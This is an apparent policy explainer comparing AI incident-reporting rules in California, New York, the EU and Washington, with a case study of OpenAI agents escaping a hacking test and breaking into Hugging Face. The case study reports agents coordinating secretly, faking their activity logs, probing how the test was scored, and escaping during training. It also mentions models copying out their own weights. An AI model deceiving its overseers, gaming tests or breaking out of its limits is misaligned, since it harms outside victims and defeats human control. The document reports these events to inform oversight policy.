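Large developers must also file a disclosure statement every two years, naming their contacts and, if the company is privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more of it. Those that fail to file risk a penalty of $1,000 a day. The office publishes a list of companies that have filed, and large developers share its running costs. The office's most important power may be to make rules, including new reporting or publication requirements, so New York could require more disclosure without passing another law.

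The amended New York act exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from public-records requests, and the exemption still applies if the office passes a report to another government body. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), however, shows only California's exemption. New York's first anonymised annual report is due in January 2028, a year after California's.

If an equivalent federal reporting rule is ever adopted, California and New York would let developers follow it instead of their own rules. New York would still require developers to send it a copy of each report at the same time as they send it to the federal authorities. California would not, so its officials could know less than federal officials about an incident in their own state. The main new requirement in Illinois's law is third-party audits, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety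 pact* (2026).

### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* distinguishes this duty from Article 73, which covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, and has its own guidance.

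The second layer is a voluntary Code of Practice, which gives developers a recognised way to comply and replaces "undue delay" with deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, publishes the full safety chapter as *Safety & Security Chapter* on its website about the act.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must give the AI Office a model report by the time they put a model on the EU market. This report contains much more than California's transparency report. The company must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must provide all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. It must also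 describe how it expects to develop the model over the next six months. The company may redact only what national security law requires it to. If the AI Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith, the company may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version without delay.

For its most capable models, a developer normally updates the report at least every six months. The Code requires an earlier update if something, such as a near miss, seriously undermines the case that the risks are acceptable. The AI Office should therefore hear about some events that hurt nobody, although the Code sets no deadline in days for reporting a near miss.

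Serious incidents do have deadlines, which depend on what happened:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the removal of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment | 15 days |

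ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) sets out the last category. Developers get longer to report a death than a computer breach, probably because an intrusion or a failing power grid can get worse by the hour, whereas it may take time to connect a death with a model.

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed and what the company is doing about it, and states what is still unknown. The root-cause analysis can come later, which addresses the Frontier Model Forum's complaint about deadlines that assume a finished investigation. The company sends updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator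 Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

EU officials must keep the reports confidential under Article 78 of the act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only when needed to reduce risks. Under the Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

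The European Commission has been able to enforce these requirements against model developers since 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or remove it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying misleading information. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million in Europe, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

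Using these powers well takes people who can read a model report critically. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter expected these obligations to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, but they wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They also complained that nobody there was responsible for tracking where the technology was heading.

### Washington

The federal government has no equivalent of these laws. A September 2026 explainer carried by CNA, the Singaporean news channel, found no broad federal duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour, alarming new capabilities or deception that has not yet caused concrete harm. General laws apply to some of the consequences. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. Some federal statutes and all 50 states require notice when certain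 personal data leaks. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that makes deceptive claims about its safeguards.

The US government's safety arrangements with AI developers are voluntary. Since August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with the Commerce Department's AI testing centre that let it examine major models before and after release. This access gives some government experts better information than a short written notice would, but a company can withdraw from its agreement.

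On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is legally unenforceable, so it creates no legal duty to report to the government.

Bills in Congress would go further. CNA described one that would make companies report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Another proposal would impose a duty of care and let the commerce secretary ask companies for evidence that they are taking precautions. The first would fill the gap more directly because it would apply before any harm occurs.

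Federal action could also weaken the state laws. In December 2025, the president issued an executive order against "onerous and excessive" state regulation of AI, and KPMG thought it was unclear whether California's and New York's acts would face a challenge. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. The second exception could matter for a company that supplies the military.

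### An example: weights stolen on a Monday

Suppose that on Monday 11 January 2027 a large developer discovers that outsiders have copied the weights of its best model. The developer sells the model in Europe and the United States and has signed the EU's Code. Nobody is hurt, but the thieves can now run the model on their own computers without the developer's filters and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

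| Regime | Who must be told | Latest day | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities | Saturday 16 January | A serious cybersecurity breach has a five-day deadline |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody | None | Theft counts only if death or bodily injury results |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody | None | The same condition applies |
| US federal law | Nobody in general; the SEC, if the company is publicly traded and the theft is material | Friday 15 January, if the company decides on the Monday that the theft is material | Four business days |

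The European deadline falls on a Saturday because the Code counts calendar days here, though it uses business days elsewhere. A careful company would file by Friday. If the AI Office received the first report on the 16th, it would expect an update by 13 February. The theft also undermines any safety argument that relied on the developer's filters, so the developer would need to revise the model report too.

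The Code expressly mentions "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", and the brackets make sense only if theft by people counts as well as a model copying itself. A company's lawyer might still argue that it need not report the theft, because the Code speaks of breaches that the model's "involvement" led to and the model played no active part. A company that had not signed the Code would have a stronger argument, because the AI Act's own definition of a serious incident doesn't mention stolen weights. It lists death and serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

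Now suppose the developer learns on Monday 1 March that someone used the stolen model in an attack that injured a hospital patient. Because the theft has resulted in bodily injury, it becomes a critical safety incident in both states. The developer must report it to New York's office by Thursday 4 March and to California's by Tuesday 16 March. At least seven weeks would have passed since the developer found the theft, during which officials could have warned hospitals and looked for the thieves.

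The state laws might apply earlier if the model had copied itself out. If it deceived the company's monitoring to do so, that could count as the fourth kind of incident, provided that the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The two states could therefore learn of an escape quickly but of a theft of the same model much later, even though the thief may be more dangerous than the escaped model.

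Even if the company had no duty to report the theft, SB 53 would limit what it could do. If its published framework promised to tell the authorities about stolen weights, breaking that promise would violate the act. The act also bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so the company could not keep claiming in public that its weights were secure, though it could say nothing.

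### The case for confidential filing

Officials might also want to keep a report about the stolen weights private, because publishing it would show other thieves which defence had failed and might warn the culprits that investigators were after them. California's legislature gave a similar reason for the exemption in SB 53, finding that public access to reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

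Supporters of confidentiality also expect companies to be more candid if their reports stay out of the news, but the state laws weaken this argument. SB 53 keeps a report from journalists and competitors, but nothing in it stops the attorney general from using the report to sue the company that filed it. New York's office must consider sending reports to the attorney general. Neither act has the safe harbour that GovAI proposes for companies that report early and candidly. A company's lawyer would therefore still have a reason to keep the report short, which is easy to do because both states ask for one plain statement.

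*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 protects employees who report certain dangers and violations. Anyone can compare a company's framework with its visible behaviour, but nobody outside the state government can see whether a company submitted its quarterly summary or whether the summary was any good.

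The anonymised yearly reports will only partly help. KPMG thinks just a few companies currently meet the thresholds, so any useful detail could identify one of them, which gives officials a reason to stay vague. If California's first report shows no incidents, readers won't know whether nothing happened, nothing met the definition, or someone didn't report an incident.

Confidentiality does less damage in Europe than in California because the EU's AI Office can check what it receives. It gets samples of the raw test outputs, can test the model itself and can fine a company for misleading it. California's emergency office gets a confidential summary and has no comparable power under SB 53. Outside scrutiny is more valuable when the recipient can verify less on its own, so public access would help more in California.

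A reasonable compromise would be to keep the contents of filings secret but publish who has filed. California could list which large developers sent their internal-use summaries each quarter, much as New York will list those that have filed ownership statements. Attackers would learn nothing from such a list, and people would ask about any developer missing from it. Incident reports need more care because even news of a theft could help the thieves, but the state could publish the number of reports after a delay.

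### Filings so far and proposed changes

By early December 2026, California did not appear to have published any count of the reports it had received, and its attorney general did not appear to have brought a case under SB 53. This is weak evidence about compliance, because the definition of an incident is so narrow that California could have received no incident reports in 2026 even if every company had obeyed the law. The quarterly summaries are a better test, because a large developer that kept to the default schedule should have sent about three by then, if it had assessed the risks of its internal use at all. In Europe, the Commission had held its enforcement powers for four months and did not appear to have announced a fine against a model developer.

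Pressure to change SB 53 grew after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but in August the company asked California to expand the act's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend, among other things, how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (CalMatters, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

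Newsom published the recommendations on 18 November. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they would expand incident reporting, require independent testing during training as well as after release, and let the state order a model shut down immediately in an emergency. The shutdown power would address a gap in the current law, under which the office that receives the reports can do very little to the model they describe.

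Legislators would still have to turn the recommendations into law and define the new incidents. If they add only loss-of-control incidents, as Newsom's order suggested, companies would have to tell California when an agent breaks out of a test, but might not have to report that outsiders had stolen their model weights.

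## Who learned of the OpenAI attack on Hugging Face, when and how?

The attack that made California reconsider SB 53 began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from attacking real systems. Agents running on those models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. California officials later concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack to them, so most people who heard about it did because a company chose to tell them.

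| Date in 2026 | Who learned | What they learned, and how |
|---|---|---|
| By 16 July | Hugging Face | Its own staff detected an intruder and shut it out |
| 16 July | The public | Hugging Face announced the intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI | Its investigation found that its own agents had probably done it |
| Later in July | The public | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |
| Date not public | Law enforcement | OpenAI contacted the authorities privately |
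| 10 August | California legislators | Companies and state officials testified at a hearing |
| 26 August | The public | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published longer accounts |
| 16 November | The public | California's attorney general alleged more than 80 losses of control |

### From the break-in to the announcements

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. It later reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, including roughly two and a half days of activity inside its own systems, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, nobody had yet traced the agents to OpenAI. But Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped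 Past California's AI Law*.

An early call from OpenAI would have been very useful to Hugging Face, because OpenAI could have told it which test the agents were taking and what they were probably looking for. In CalMatters' transcript of the 10 August hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), a cybersecurity specialist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory said that safety filters on leading commercial models had stopped Hugging Face from using them to process the attack data, so it had to finish its investigation with a Chinese model that anyone can download and run.

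OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July, according to its technical report, published in August. That was a week after the last action Hugging Face recorded and four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly. OpenAI then announced that several models had taken part, including the already released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. A day before this announcement, it had disclosed a separate escape by another unreleased model, which had posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

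Much less is public about what OpenAI told law enforcement. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the incident. KQED's account of the statement doesn't include which agencies OpenAI contacted, when it did so or what it provided. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether investigators received technical evidence or only a notification, or whether they heard before the public did.

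The other official channels produced little public information. OpenAI was not publicly traded, so the federal four-day rule for publicly traded companies did not apply. If the EU's Code of Practice covers an attack that starts in a developer's own test, a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach would have been due by 25 July, five days after OpenAI discovered the attack. No such report is publicly known, but these reports are confidential, so OpenAI may have filed one. OpenAI told the California hearing that it had begun to share lessons about safe testing with the American and British government institutes that evaluate AI models.

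Publication most clearly affected a rival, Anthropic. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats there, told the hearing that news of the attack had led the company to search about 141,000 logs of its tests. It found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations, because a contractor had left the test connected to the internet. Anthropic halted the testing, notified the organisations and asked an outside group to review the incidents. If OpenAI had sent only a confidential report to the state of California, Anthropic would have had no reason to look unless the state passed the warning on.

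### What METR and Redwood could examine

OpenAI's witness at the hearing, John Lindsay, promised that the company would not be the judge of its own conduct. The security firm CrowdStrike was helping with the investigation, and two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, were studying the agents' behaviour and would publish their own findings.

METR published its findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI. According to Mission Local's account of the findings, about 1,200 agents had found an improvised message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. Agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI had said in July that the models went to Hugging Face because the answers to their test might be there, but METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to work out how the test was scored. If METR is right, hiding the answers in future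 tests would not remove the main motive for such an attack.

The two groups worked under terms they had agreed with OpenAI. They could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had noticed irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to investigate:

- how effective the company's safeguards against such an incident had been;
- how far its security failures extended;
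- how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

So the investigators could explain what the agents did, but not whether people at OpenAI should have stopped them sooner. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, praised the work and said it left open what OpenAI knew and when. The narrow period studied makes this harder to settle, because Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, weeks before that period began. Nothing suggests that METR or Redwood hid these limits, and a short study of agent behaviour is useful. But a regulator deciding whether to let the testing resume would need answers to the questions that OpenAI kept out of the study.

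Even so, California probably learned more from these voluntary accounts than it would have from reports under its own law, SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, made the same point at the hearing, before OpenAI had given its full account. A company could meet the law's reporting duty with a single page.

### Why the attack "did not meet the threshold"

Bauer-Kahan asked Jonathan Snow, the deputy director for homeland security at California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), whether any reports had arrived through the state's SB 53 portal. Snow didn't answer yes or no, but said that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". Earlier he had told legislators that the summer's incidents became known through voluntary public disclosure, not a reporting obligation.

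Snow did not go through the statutory definition with the committee, but it supports most of his conclusion. Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require harm, and nobody reported an injury from the attack. The disclosed damage was also well below the act's threshold for a catastrophe, since Hugging Face found that the agents had reached no customer content except five datasets.

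Loss of control sounds like the category closest to the attack, since OpenAI's agents broke into a company that nobody had told them to touch. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) summarises the act as requiring that the loss of control result in death or bodily injury, so one injured person is enough, but an attack that only compromises servers does not qualify. Bauer-Kahan wrongly told the hearing that the loss of control must foreseeably kill or seriously injure 50 people or do $1 billion in damage.

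That leaves deception of the developer, which requires no injury but doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring it out. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to bring out hacking, and faking logs to mislead OpenAI is a different behaviour, so a state lawyer could reasonably argue that the exclusion does not apply. KQED wrote that the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, which goes further than the act's wording.

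The lawyer would still have to show that the deception revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could reply that the agents took very little and that its released models have safeguards the test lacked. The state could answer that hundreds of agents had coordinated an attack nobody ordered and hidden part of what they did. Cal OES's conclusion is defensible, but less obvious than the exchange at the hearing made it seem. Snow also spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood published the evidence about faked logs. When Mission Local asked the office in September, a spokesperson said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't settle whether this incident involved reportable deception.

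The outcome fits badly with the law's stated purpose. In the act's opening findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), legislators wrote that timely reporting lets the government monitor, assess and respond when advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public. The summer's intrusions seem a very clear example of a capability emerging, since Snow himself described them as the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models compromising the live systems of uninvolved parties on their own.

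State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, so no court will test the claim, and Wiener has an interest in making it. But the bill would at least have required yearly outside audits of the leading companies' safety practices.

### The Australian Medicare portal

California's complaint alleges that OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. One of these sites was the statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about the access in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a general public inbox, as Fischer and Presta describe. A parliamentary hearing followed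 in October.

At least 72 days therefore passed between the access and the email. Some of that delay came from slow detection, which a reporting deadline can't fix. The last month of delay is harder to excuse, because OpenAI published its long account of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, about two weeks before it told Australia that one of OpenAI's agents had been inside a government portal.

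A company may need weeks to work out what an agent took, but it can send a two-line warning on the first day. The victim can then preserve its access records, which many organisations delete after a few months, and check for other intruders who used the same opening. Hugging Face didn't need a warning to notice the attack, but Australia apparently depended on one.

A wider reporting duty in California might not have helped. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to notify an organisation whose systems its model has broken into, and it gives Cal OES no obvious reason to contact the Australian government. To protect a victim, a law would have to require the developer to notify someone at the victim organisation who can act, such as the agency's security team.

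### The attorney general's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's non-profit foundation and its operating company in San Francisco Superior Court. He had announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena, a legal demand for information. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* dates the subpoena to September, while IBTimes UK dates it to October.

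The suit makes two claims, neither of which requires a critical safety incident. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state says OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents were escaping. The second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

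The complaint alleges that by the time of the suit OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had told the state's investigators that there were more than 80. If both figures are right, the public had heard about roughly a third of them. The larger figure covers losses of control during testing, some of which may never have reached an outside system, so Bonta's description of the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents" could be misread as meaning 80 successful hacks.

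Nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell which incidents were serious and which were trivial. Bonta's office says that OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about the incidents, and Lecher reported the same complaint about dozens of them in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*. The investigation seems to have produced a count of the incidents but no descriptions of them.

The complaint describes some cases in more detail, including incidents involving RubyGems, a public library of software, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. It also alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent escaped during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

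OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address misaligned model activity since the attack. He said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that the company would keep working with the attorney general. No court has ruled on the claims.

The reply has some merit. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed intrusions in the summer, and a laboratory that didn't disclose its own would have given Bonta less evidence to use. Other developers may conclude from the suit that if they give an investigator an honest count, it will end up in a press release. But the state accuses OpenAI of unsafe testing and misleading statements, and wouldn't drop those claims just because rivals had the same problem. The gap between 27 and 80 also weakens OpenAI's claim that it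 was transparent, unless most of the missing incidents turn out to be minor.

The suit asks the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. It could count violations differently, for instance by counting each misleading statement. But an order changing how OpenAI runs its tests would probably matter much more to the company than the penalties.

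### How California might repair the reporting rule

In August, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to be strengthened. At the hearing that month, Lindsay said the company supported rules requiring developers to "report serious safety incidents", but he did not say what should count as serious. When Bauer-Kahan pressed him on the act's definition of loss of control, he said the term had technical and legal meanings and that he couldn't classify the Hugging Face attack until the investigation ended. The effect of any request to widen SB 53 depends on that definition, because a company can support reporting in general and still favour a definition that rarely requires a report.

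The state recommendations that Newsom released on 18 November would widen incident reporting and cut the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). SB 53 already protects current staff who report dangers, and the recommendations would extend that protection to contractors and former employees.

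Developers would have to prepare verified protocols for shutting down their own models, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Officials could use the state's proposed shutdown power only with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, and would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. After each order, Cal OES would investigate and update its safety guidance. A developer could challenge the order in court but would have to comply unless a judge suspended it.

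The shorter deadline would have made less difference to the Hugging Face case than the wider definition. If the attack had been reportable, OpenAI's discovery on 20 July would have required a report by 4 August under the present rule and by 22 July under the new one, but OpenAI told the public in July anyway. In the Medicare case, a 48-hour rule would have informed California's officials in August, when Australia still didn't know, so they could have told Australia.

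A report due within 48 hours would have to be provisional. OpenAI's outside investigators had to work through billions of agent actions, so nobody could have given a reliable account of the Hugging Face attack in two days. The state should treat the first report as an alert and ask for the explanation later, as the EU's Code does.

Even a wider incident definition could miss some attacks. Counsel Stack's copy of the act limits the reporting duty to incidents involving a developer's "frontier models", which the act defines by training compute. Guru told the hearing that one of the models in Anthropic's three intrusions was not a frontier model and suggested reconsidering the compute threshold. A better rule might cover any model that a frontier developer runs, since a break-in by a smaller model would have been just as bad for Hugging Face.

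The main objection to a wider trigger is that reports of minor incidents would overwhelm Cal OES. The Frontier Model Forum makes this argument in general terms, and the office's remark about not reporting every cybersecurity incident suggests the same concern. The seriousness of the problem depends on which incidents must be reported. If the law covered every blocked attempt by an agent to reach a forbidden address, automated monitoring might generate thousands of reports, and officials would soon stop reading them.

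Based on the 2026 figures, a reporting trigger limited to real losses of control would probably be manageable. Anthropic searched 141,000 logs and found three cases that reached outside organisations. OpenAI counted more than 80 losses of control, though the accounts of the suit don't give the period. If five large developers each reported 80 such events a year, Cal OES would receive about eight reports a week. A small technical team could read them and see patterns that no single company can.

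The state could reduce the load further by setting two deadlines. A developer would report within 48 hours if an agent entered someone else's system, evaded monitoring or kept running after staff tried to stop it. The developer would list contained cases in the quarterly summary it already owes the state. Under these rules, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack within 48 hours, and the state would have learned of the company's other incidents without a subpoena.

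It is less certain whether Cal OES could act on such reports. Snow told the August hearing that his division was still establishing standard procedures for responding to an extreme AI event. Legislators could start introducing bills on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Until they change the law, another attack like the one on Hugging Face could fall outside it too.

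## Who should be told about large training runs?

Before starting a training run, a developer knows roughly how much compute the run will need, because the developer has to reserve chips, arrange electricity and decide how much data to use. Nobody can test whether a model can hack or help make a weapon until the model exists. A notice about training compute can therefore reach officials months before any test result.

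Notice of a large training run tells officials who is making a powerful model and when, but not what the model will be able to do. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) suggested using a very large amount of compute as an initial test for which models regulators should examine, since nobody can reliably predict which ones will be dangerous.

### Estimating the size of a run

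The usual estimate of a language model's training compute is based on the number of parameters (weights) in the model and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it processes in training.

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations the computer does per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct each parameter afterwards takes about four more.

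For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

A model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 floating-point operations would be above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but below California's threshold of 10^26, so its developer would have duties in Europe but none in California. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, used about as much training compute, which Meta put at 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

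The formula can be badly wrong if it includes parameters that the model doesn't use for each token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that its V3 model had 671 billion parameters, used 37 billion of them per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The correct count, 37 billion, gives 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the EU threshold. Counting all 671 billion would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model well over the threshold.

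The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model generates attempts at tasks and then learns from them. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six more. If the 400-billion-parameter model generated 10 trillion tokens of attempts and learned from all of them, this would add 3.2 × 10^25 operations and bring the total to 6.8 × 10^25. An outsider who knew only the model's size and the amount of pretraining text would miss almost half of the compute. California counts reinforcement learning towards its threshold, so the developer would have to include this compute there.

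The formula also leaves out compute spent on running a finished model, and the laws mostly do the same. If customers had the example model write a trillion tokens a day, they would use as much compute in 45 days as its original training did. With more compute, a model can work longer on a hard problem, or a company can run more copies at once. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and officials could not have learned from a notice about training how many agents OpenAI was running.

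### One compulsory survey in Washington

The United States briefly required companies to report their training runs. In October 2023, President Biden signed *EO 14110*, an executive order that directed the Commerce Department to require information from companies developing, or intending to develop, powerful general-purpose models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about industries that support national defence. Companies had to describe their current and planned training, how they protected it, who held the model weights and how the models performed in tests for dangerous abilities.

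The order set the threshold at 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) noted in *From Principles to Rules* that the order's reporting requirements covered systems more advanced than any that existed at the time. In practice, the main threshold applied to companies' plans.

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second, roughly the full speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Such a cluster could in theory complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 12 days, though real training rarely reaches even half the theoretical speed. Building the cluster takes far longer than that, so a report on its construction could come well before any report on a run.

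The Commerce Department sent companies a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) confirmed that the department had used its powers to compel reports, especially of safety test results. The companies' answers have stayed secret. The Defense Production Act bars officials from publishing them unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence.

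In September 2024 the department proposed, in a draft rule in the Federal Register (2024), to make the reports regular. Every three months, a company would list the runs above 10^26 that it planned for the next six months. The notice due on 15 April, for example, would cover plans up to 15 October. A run starting on 16 October could wait for the July notice, so officials would normally hear of a planned run at least three months ahead. They would then send questions about security, ownership of the weights and test results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The department put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies had to report, that would be about 330 hours each, which companies training models of this size could easily manage.

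The draft also estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, a strangely wide range from a department that had surveyed the industry eight months earlier. Either the survey had not settled the question or officials did not want to reveal the answer. The department cited a public tracker from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the compute used to train AI models, for its claim that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

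The U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records that President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The draft rule does not appear to have become final, so the January 2024 survey is the only compulsory collection the government is publicly known to have completed. The survey power came from the Defense Production Act, so another president could revive the survey as long as Congress keeps renewing the act.

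Current federal arrangements start much later in a model's life. Under a voluntary framework, the government has up to 30 days to review a frontier model before its public release, according to Hayes, Jolson and colleagues in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. By then the company has finished most of the training and may have used the model internally for months. California's SB 53 doesn't fill this gap, because it uses a compute threshold to decide which companies have duties but doesn't require them to report how much compute they use.

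### Two weeks' notice in Europe

Under Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the 10^25 threshold or after the developer learns that it will. The act's preamble notes that companies plan these runs and allocate the compute in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold.

If the 3.6 × 10^25 run took 90 days at a steady pace, it would pass the threshold on day 25. Even a company that claimed not to have foreseen this would have to notify the Commission by day 39, with more than seven weeks of training left. A company that had calculated this in its training plan would have to notify sooner, possibly before training began.

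The notice can be short, since it only has to show that the model meets the threshold. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and doesn't pose systemic risk. The developer must also record the training compute in technical documentation, which the AI Office can ask to see. The Commission has to publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The public should therefore eventually learn which models are on the list, but not necessarily how large each run was.

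These duties apply to companies that put models on the European market. A developer that trains a model elsewhere, only for its own staff to use, may not have to notify anyone.

### Asking the companies that sell compute

The American survey and the European notice both depend on developers to report themselves. Cloud providers could offer a check on these reports because they know how much computing power each customer has bought. Schuett and colleagues cite several proposals to give providers such a role, including one by Egan and Heim for "know your customer" checks like those in banking.

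Biden's order told the Commerce Department to turn part of this idea into a rule, and in January 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a draft, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. American cloud providers would have had to verify their foreign customers' identities and report any foreign transaction that "results or could result in the training of a large AI model" useful for cyberattacks (quoted in Akin Gump, *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*). They would have had nothing to report if a customer and all its owners were American, so the rule would have given the government no way to check what OpenAI or Anthropic told it about their own runs.

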